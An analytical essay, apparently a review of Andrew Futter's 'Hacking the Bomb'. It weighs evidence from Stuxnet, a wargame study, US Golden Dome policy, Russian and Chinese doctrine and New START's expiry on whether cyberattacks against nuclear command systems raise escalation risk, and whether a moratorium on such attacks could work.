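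North Korea adopted a nuclear law in 2022 that threatens pre-emptive nuclear use if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "on the horizon". Jacquelyn Schneider, an American scholar of cyber conflict, cites the law in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* and argues that a state in North Korea's position would strike first if it came to see its forces as even slightly more vulnerable. The law fits Futter's fears, but it is weak evidence about the effect of hacking because North Korea also had good reason to fear bombs and missiles.

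### What Stuxnet can prove

Stuxnet killed nobody and led to no war, but this is weak evidence that Futter exaggerates the danger, because Iran had no nuclear weapons in 2010. It had no deterrent to doubt and no weapons that it might rush to use before losing them, so Stuxnet could not have caused the kind of escalation that Futter describes. We can infer very little from Stuxnet about what Russia or China would do after finding malware in their missile forces.

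Stuxnet is better evidence on whether sabotage delays a programme. Lewis says it slowed Iranian enrichment by a few months and was never more than an annoyance. The Times says it was effective for several years, until the Iranians worked out what was happening and recovered. Both could be true if the operation ran for years but set Iran back only months. Iran was still installing thousands of centrifuges before the 2015 nuclear deal limited its programme. A few months is a small part of the five years between the worm's discovery and the deal, though defenders of sabotage could say every month helped the diplomats.

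Sabotage also did not spare Iran from bombing. Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants, except for one at Isfahan that inspectors had not yet seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

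International inspectors were still reporting on Natanz in November 2010, months after Stuxnet came to light. In November 2026, by contrast, Iran was still keeping them out of the sites bombed in 2025, and it told them that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). This difference in access is a real point in favour of sabotage over bombing, at least when the target has no bomb yet. But it does not undermine Futter's main use of Stuxnet, which is as evidence that the United States was willing and able to attack other states' nuclear infrastructure. Klare (2019), in *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?*, draws the same conclusion from the operations against Iran and North Korea.

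### A wargame with 580 players

In his review of *Hacking the Bomb*, Rajeev Sabherwal complained that Futter had assumed how some states would respond, and proposed war games as one way to check. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer did roughly that in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), with 580 players in 115 teams. They cite Futter's book among works predicting that uncertainty about hacking will make nuclear use more likely.

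Each team had four to six people, who acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, a rival of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and moved in troops. In a second, more serious crisis, the rival invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a secret way to cut off the rival's ability to launch nuclear weapons. They told some teams that the rival had an exploit against them. Other teams were in both situations or neither. Teams wrote down what they would do, but they had no live opponent and did not see the results of their choices.

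| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the most dangerous if fear of hacking pushes leaders to strike first. Many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious, and some doubted that their weapons would work at all. In the second crisis, these teams were the least likely to go on alert, while almost 90% of the teams with an exploit did so.

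The exploit was also very tempting. In the second crisis, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still wrote such an attack into their plans, although nobody had told them it was possible. Of the 43 teams whose written plans discussed destroying or disabling the rival's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack. Players trusted the exploit more than the vulnerability, although they had read almost the same description of how uncertain each was.

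Each group had only about 29 teams, so the 41% and 28% on alert in the first crisis are roughly twelve teams and eight, and chance could easily explain the gap. The evidence on nuclear use is stronger. About nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, that would happen well under 1% of the time.

These results count against Futter's account of "use them or lose them", but they support his conclusion that governments should not seek such weapons. They fit Gartzke and Lindsay's model better, since the danger came from attackers who thought they had an advantage. The results also support Futter's worry that fear of disabling attacks would lead governments to put readiness ahead of safety. Some teams responded to the vulnerability by letting lower-ranking commanders launch, or by automating the decision. One told its commanders to retaliate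 with nuclear weapons even if the rival had attacked only the command system.

Futter's argument is most convincing when a country's systems fail one after another while missiles might be on their way, but the game did not test that situation. Players with a vulnerability were only told in an intelligence report that their rival could attack their systems. The exploit was deliberately extreme, and the researchers thought a real one like it was unlikely unless a country had a highly centralised command system with few backups. Only 16% of the players described themselves as nuclear experts. The two countries in the game were equals, so its results are less relevant to a confrontation between the United States and North Korea.

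### Cyberattacks rarely escalate, but few have targeted nuclear forces

Outside the nuclear field, the evidence that cyberattacks cause escalation is thin. Schneider's survey in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* covers collections of real cases, studies of conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments. In all of them, researchers found that cyber operations were not associated with more violent crises and sometimes seemed to calm them. Schneider contrasts this work with the pessimism of most writing on nuclear weapons and hacking, much of which she thinks rests on unfounded assumptions about what hackers can do and how leaders would react.

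This should lower confidence that a cyberattack on a missile force would lead to war, but not very far, because the record contains so little about nuclear forces. Schneider and colleagues say that no large database of attacks on nuclear command systems exists. Scholars' usual explanations for restraint, that cyberattacks do little lasting physical damage and provoke less emotion than bombs, also fit such attacks badly. An attack that might leave a country unable to retaliate could matter enormously even if it broke nothing and lasted an hour. The US government has treated cyberattacks on nuclear command systems as a special case. Klare points out that its 2018 nuclear policy named them among the non-nuclear attacks that could justify a nuclear response.

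Futter often can't verify his arguments, as Bandyopadhyay objected, but secrecy also prevents people who think the danger is small from verifying theirs. Governments may have broken into each other's nuclear systems many times without consequences, which would count against Futter, or they may have held back because they share his fears.

Schneider's work also raises a problem for Futter's advice to keep nuclear systems simple, secure and separate. Schneider argues that separating them from conventional systems makes deliberate attackers more certain of what they are hitting, and that a simple network with a few central hubs is easier to disable than one with many small parts and many routes between them. In her analysis, a separate but complicated network resists hacking best, but it is also the least efficient and the most expensive to build.

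## Have Futter's predictions come true, and could a ban work?

Much of what Futter warned about in 2016 has since happened. China has more than doubled its nuclear arsenal, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces has expired, and Beijing and Moscow complain publicly about American plans to defeat missiles before launch. But Futter predicted these changes as effects of the "left of launch" policy, and they usually have better explanations than fear of hacking.

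### American policy since 2016

Futter asked the next president to rule out cyberattacks on nuclear systems, or at least to limit them. Donald Trump instead made it easier, in 2018, for the military to get approval for offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Review of January 2019 treated attacks on missiles before launch as a standard part of missile defence, alongside interceptors. Such attacks could use bombs as well as malware. But the Pentagon would still rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deal with Russia's and China's intercontinental missiles, and limit its homeland defences to rogue states such as North Korea. Joe Biden's administration kept that limit in its 2022 review.

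Trump removed it in January 2025 with the order that began Golden Dome, his planned missile shield for the United States (Federal Register, 2025). He gave the Pentagon 60 days to plan a defence against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which plainly includes Russia and China. The plan had to cover ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch". In a separate item, Trump asked for "non-kinetic capabilities" to support the weapons that physically destroy missiles. He didn't mention cyberattacks, and "non-kinetic" could mean jamming. Suspicious Russian officials could still read the two items together and conclude that the Americans meant to plant malware in Russian missiles.

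In 2016 Futter thought the planners had only rogue states in mind, but he objected that Russia and China couldn't be sure of that. Russia and China now know that American missile defence is aimed at them, though they still don't know how much of it involves hacking. In the same order, Trump promised to guarantee America's own "secure second-strike capability", meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, while asking for tools that could make Russian and Chinese leaders less certain that they could retaliate.

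Officials have said little in public about what cyber operations would contribute. *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) reports that Trump talked mainly about space-based interceptors when he presented the project in May 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it a "system of systems" that would draw on past investments, a description broad enough that it could include cyber operations.

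The cost of intercepting missiles, which first drew American officers to left of launch, has grown. Trump said the Golden Dome missile shield would cost $175 billion and take three years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, based on plans for stopping one or two North Korean missiles. Senator Angus King told Pentagon officials that the "economics don't work" against a Russian or Chinese attack with hundreds or thousands of missiles. The less affordable interception looks, the more tempting it is to disable missiles on the ground, and Golden Dome makes it tempting to do this to Russia and China, the two countries Futter was most worried about provoking.

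### What Russia and China say they fear

The best evidence for Futter's prediction of Russian and Chinese alarm is the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), which Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin signed in Moscow on 8 May and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English. The two leaders complained that Golden Dome would encourage work on "kinetic and non-kinetic means" for the "left-of-launch defeat" of missiles and the infrastructure behind them. They also accused unnamed nuclear powers of trying to weaken the "reliability and effectiveness" of other countries' deterrents. Futter had made much the same point nine years earlier. Liang notes that Russia and China's earlier complaints about American missile defence, such as one in June 2019, were brief and much less specific.

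The sentence about left of launch is only one of many complaints, however, and the word "cyber" does not appear in the document. Xi and Putin gave far more space to American alliances, missiles stationed near their borders, the sharing of nuclear weapons with allies, and weapons in space. The attack they described in most detail, which would work without hacking, begins with precision conventional weapons, perhaps combined with nuclear ones, and ends with interceptors stopping a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". Futter reported in 2016 that Chinese planners already feared an attack like this.

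A joint statement is also weak evidence of what leaders privately believe. Both governments are modernising their own nuclear forces and have an interest in blaming Washington for the arms race. They may worry about hacking less than they say, or they may worry more, since complaining about it would draw attention to a weakness.

Xi and Putin returned to the subject in Beijing on 20 May 2026, a week after Xi had hosted Trump there, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026). This time they objected to a system meant to destroy missiles "at all stages of their flight and before they are launched", in the translation in The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). They added that their assessments of May 2025 remained relevant. But the passage on strategic stability doesn't repeat the words about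 kinetic and non-kinetic means in an unofficial English version of the full text, *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*.

That passage includes a new phrase, "active suppression of launches", in a list of strategies that Xi and Putin attributed to American-led alliances. Although the phrase sounds like "left of launch", they followed it with a reference to pre-emptive missile strikes. They discussed information security separately, as a matter for United Nations rules, and did not connect it to nuclear weapons. The objection to attacks before launch therefore remains, but the hint about hacking is weaker than before.

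### China has more weapons and the same promise

Futter thought that fear of hacking might lead China to build more nuclear weapons of more kinds, and to reconsider its promise never to use them first. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 260 warheads in 2016 and about 600 at the start of 2025. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found three new fields with roughly 300 missile silos between them.

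China's nuclear build-up gives some indication of what it feared. Its hundreds of new silos look more like a response to American interceptors and conventional missiles than to American hackers, who might disable every missile of one type through the same flaw. China has also diversified its arsenal, and in September 2025 it paraded nuclear missiles designed for launch from land, sea and air. This variety would help against a shared flaw, but also against most other threats. Rivalry with the United States over Taiwan would give China reasons to expand its arsenal even without the threat of cyberattacks.

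Futter's suggestion that China might abandon its promise not to use nuclear weapons first has not come true so far. China proposed a treaty on no first use to the other main nuclear powers in 2024 and repeated its own pledge in a white paper in November 2025. But the Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land. This wouldn't break the pledge if the warning were real, but it would leave Chinese leaders less time to check whether it was. If the Pentagon is right, China is moving towards the hurried decisions that Futter feared, although the threat of a conventional first strike would be reason enough even without cyberattacks.

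### Russian doctrine and the end of New START

Russia comes closer to fitting his argument. In June 2020 Putin published the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One was an enemy's action against critical government or military sites, if losing them would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear forces. The wording is broad enough to cover a cyberattack, and Putin kept the condition when he revised the policy in November 2024. The United States has had a similar policy since 2018.

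Whether these policies make the world more dangerous depends on how well they deter cyberattacks. A hacker's superiors might hold back if they thought getting caught could lead to nuclear war. But if hackers broke in anyway, or a third party posing as one of the two governments did, the victim would already have said publicly that it might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

It is much harder to show that American cyber plans led Putin to write the condition. The threats he listed in 2020 included missile defences, precision weapons and attack drones, but not hacking. When he presented new nuclear weapons in 2018, he justified them as a response to American missile defence and to the US withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited it. Futter was right that Russia would have more reason to modernise, but it had begun doing so well before 2016.

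He also expected Russia to have less reason to agree to further cuts, and there have been none. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, which Putin blamed on Western support for Ukraine. Putin later offered to observe the limits for one more year, but Washington never formally accepted. The Standard reports that American critics of an extension wanted the freedom to respond to China's build-up. China regretted the treaty's end and endorsed a freeze at its ceilings, as the Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) pointed out, but those ceilings had never applied to China.

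Xi and Putin said in 2025 that American policy had created "hardly surmountable obstacles" to arms control. They were referring to the whole combination of strike weapons and missile defences, of which hacking was at most a small part. The war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal are enough to explain the end of New START.

The expiry of New START also matters to Futter's argument because it ended a legally binding promise by both sides not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that each used to check the other's compliance. The rule was narrow, but it protected some of the systems that each government uses to monitor the other's nuclear forces.

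### Have other countries copied the idea?

Futter expected other states to develop their own cyberattacks against missiles, and South Korea is the clearest example. In 2023 its defence ministry announced Kill Web, a concept for disrupting North Korean missiles before launch using cyber operations, electronic warfare and other means. South Korea is an American ally facing the same missiles, so it may well have taken the idea from the Americans. Other countries may not have needed any encouragement. American intelligence chiefs told Congress in January 2017 that more than 30 countries were already developing offensive cyber capabilities. That is far too many to attribute mainly to a policy the Pentagon had only just begun to discuss openly.

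Hackers have since attacked military communications and broken into nuclear agencies. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian armed forces used. Hackers also broke into the networks of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, in 2020 and 2025. The American government attributed the first campaign to Russian intelligence, and Microsoft linked the second to Chinese groups. Neither is known to have reached weapons or launch systems, which fits Futter's view that espionage is common and sabotage rarer. No government has publicly accused another of disabling its nuclear command system. Even if "hacking the bomb" is now a norm, there is little public evidence of such attacks on a nuclear-armed state's deterrent, except perhaps in North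 Korea's missile tests.

Since 2020, Futter has placed hacking in a wider context. *Strategic Non-Nuclear Weapons and the Onset of a Third Nuclear Age* (2021), which he wrote with the political scientist Benjamin Zala, treats cyber operations as one of several technologies that can threaten nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, along with missile defences, precision missiles and anti-satellite weapons. This wider view more convincingly explains what Russia and China have done since 2016, but it also weakens the case against left-of-launch hacking in particular. If governments fear the combination, giving up one part may not reassure them much.

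### What Futter wanted instead

Futter proposed instead that governments keep their nuclear command systems simple and separate from other networks, share information about threats from third parties, and agree to a moratorium on cyberattacks against one another's nuclear command systems.

Any government can start on the first part alone. Separation might help a deliberate attacker, as Schneider objected, but it would still reduce the risk that hackers targeting conventional missiles cut off nuclear ones by mistake.

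The second part has a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if they detected signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date. In 2013 the United States and Russia also agreed to use the communications link between their nuclear risk centres for messages about cyber incidents.

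Reporting an intrusion is difficult for a government because the report reveals that somebody got in, and perhaps how the government found out. The recipient may also be the intruder. Warning a rival about terrorists is easier, because neither government wants terrorists to cause a launch and the warning need not expose a weakness in the sender's own systems.

### Could anyone enforce a moratorium?

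Arms control treaties have usually limited things that inspectors or satellites can count, but nobody can count malware, and a government could copy or delete it in seconds. A state would have to open its intelligence agencies' computers to prove that it had no means of attacking a rival's missiles, and open its nuclear command system to foreigners to prove that nobody had attacked its own.

Since at least 2019, some supporters of limits have replied that states could restrict targets instead of weapons. States would promise not to use cyberweapons against nuclear command systems, without having to agree on what counts as a cyberweapon or give any up. India and Pakistan have had a rule of this kind since 1991, when their agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations came into force. It covers any action meant to damage an enrichment plant, so it would probably forbid a Stuxnet-style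 attack. To make the rule work, the two governments exchange lists of the covered sites every January. Exchanging lists is harder for command systems, because a list of the protected networks would be very useful to a spy. A ban could describe the networks in general terms, but then an attacker could claim not to have known that a particular network carried nuclear orders.

Restricting targets doesn't solve the problem of finding out who broke the rule. Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics left false clues pointing to North Korea. Investigators can often work out who was responsible in weeks or months, but in a nuclear crisis leaders might have only minutes. This is a strong objection to relying on a ban during a crisis, but a weaker one in peacetime, when investigators have longer. Futter argues that attackers have to break in during peacetime if they want to disable missiles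 later.

Espionage may be the hardest problem for a ban. Spies and saboteurs can break into a system in the same way, so a ban on sabotage alone wouldn't help a government that found an intruder work out which it was. A ban on all intrusion would be clearer, but governments would be reluctant to accept it because they want to know whether a rival is preparing to launch. Accurate intelligence that it isn't can also calm a crisis.

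A wider ban could also make the remaining intrusions more frightening. As a hypothetical example, suppose hackers break into a country's nuclear networks 100 times, 95 times to spy and five times to prepare sabotage. A ban on all intrusion deters 80% of the spying intrusions but only 20% of the sabotage ones, because a government that wants to disable missiles in a war has more at stake. The total falls from 100 to 23, but the share meant to prepare sabotage rises from 5% to about 17%.

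| | Spies | Saboteurs | Chance that an intruder is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Ban on all intrusion | 19 | 4 | 17% |

The ban has helped, since there are far fewer intrusions and slightly fewer saboteurs. But a government that finds an intruder now has more than three times as much reason to suspect sabotage. If the ban deterred saboteurs better than spies, the government would have less reason to suspect it. Which outcome is more likely depends on how much each government values its wartime options, which governments don't publish.

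A promise can be useful even if nobody can verify it. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement restricted the purpose of hacking but not the tools. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, though the decline had started before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. A similar promise about nuclear command might also lose its effect after a few years. It would still give officials who opposed a risky operation an argument against it, and it would make a discovered attack harder to excuse as normal practice.

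The United States would probably not want a ban that protected North Korea's missiles. It could agree with Russia and China not to attack one another's command systems, without covering other countries' systems. This is less than Futter wanted, because American hackers would keep developing their methods and the Russians would still wonder where else they might use them. But it would deal with the most dangerous targets first.

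### No agreement yet

No public agreement among the nuclear powers specifically bans cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The closest general rule is a voluntary United Nations norm from 2015 against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and it doesn't mention nuclear command.

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention cyberattacks, command systems or attacks before launch. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders also gave no time frame for the dialogue and made no arms-control commitments. Daryl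 Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the statement on nuclear war but said, "We need action on disarmament diplomacy."

China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. That is a reasonable objection to a treaty that limits warheads, but a much weaker one to a promise not to interfere with command systems. Such a promise would not require anyone to count warheads, and China would gain more from it than Russia or the United States because it has fewer missiles to lose.
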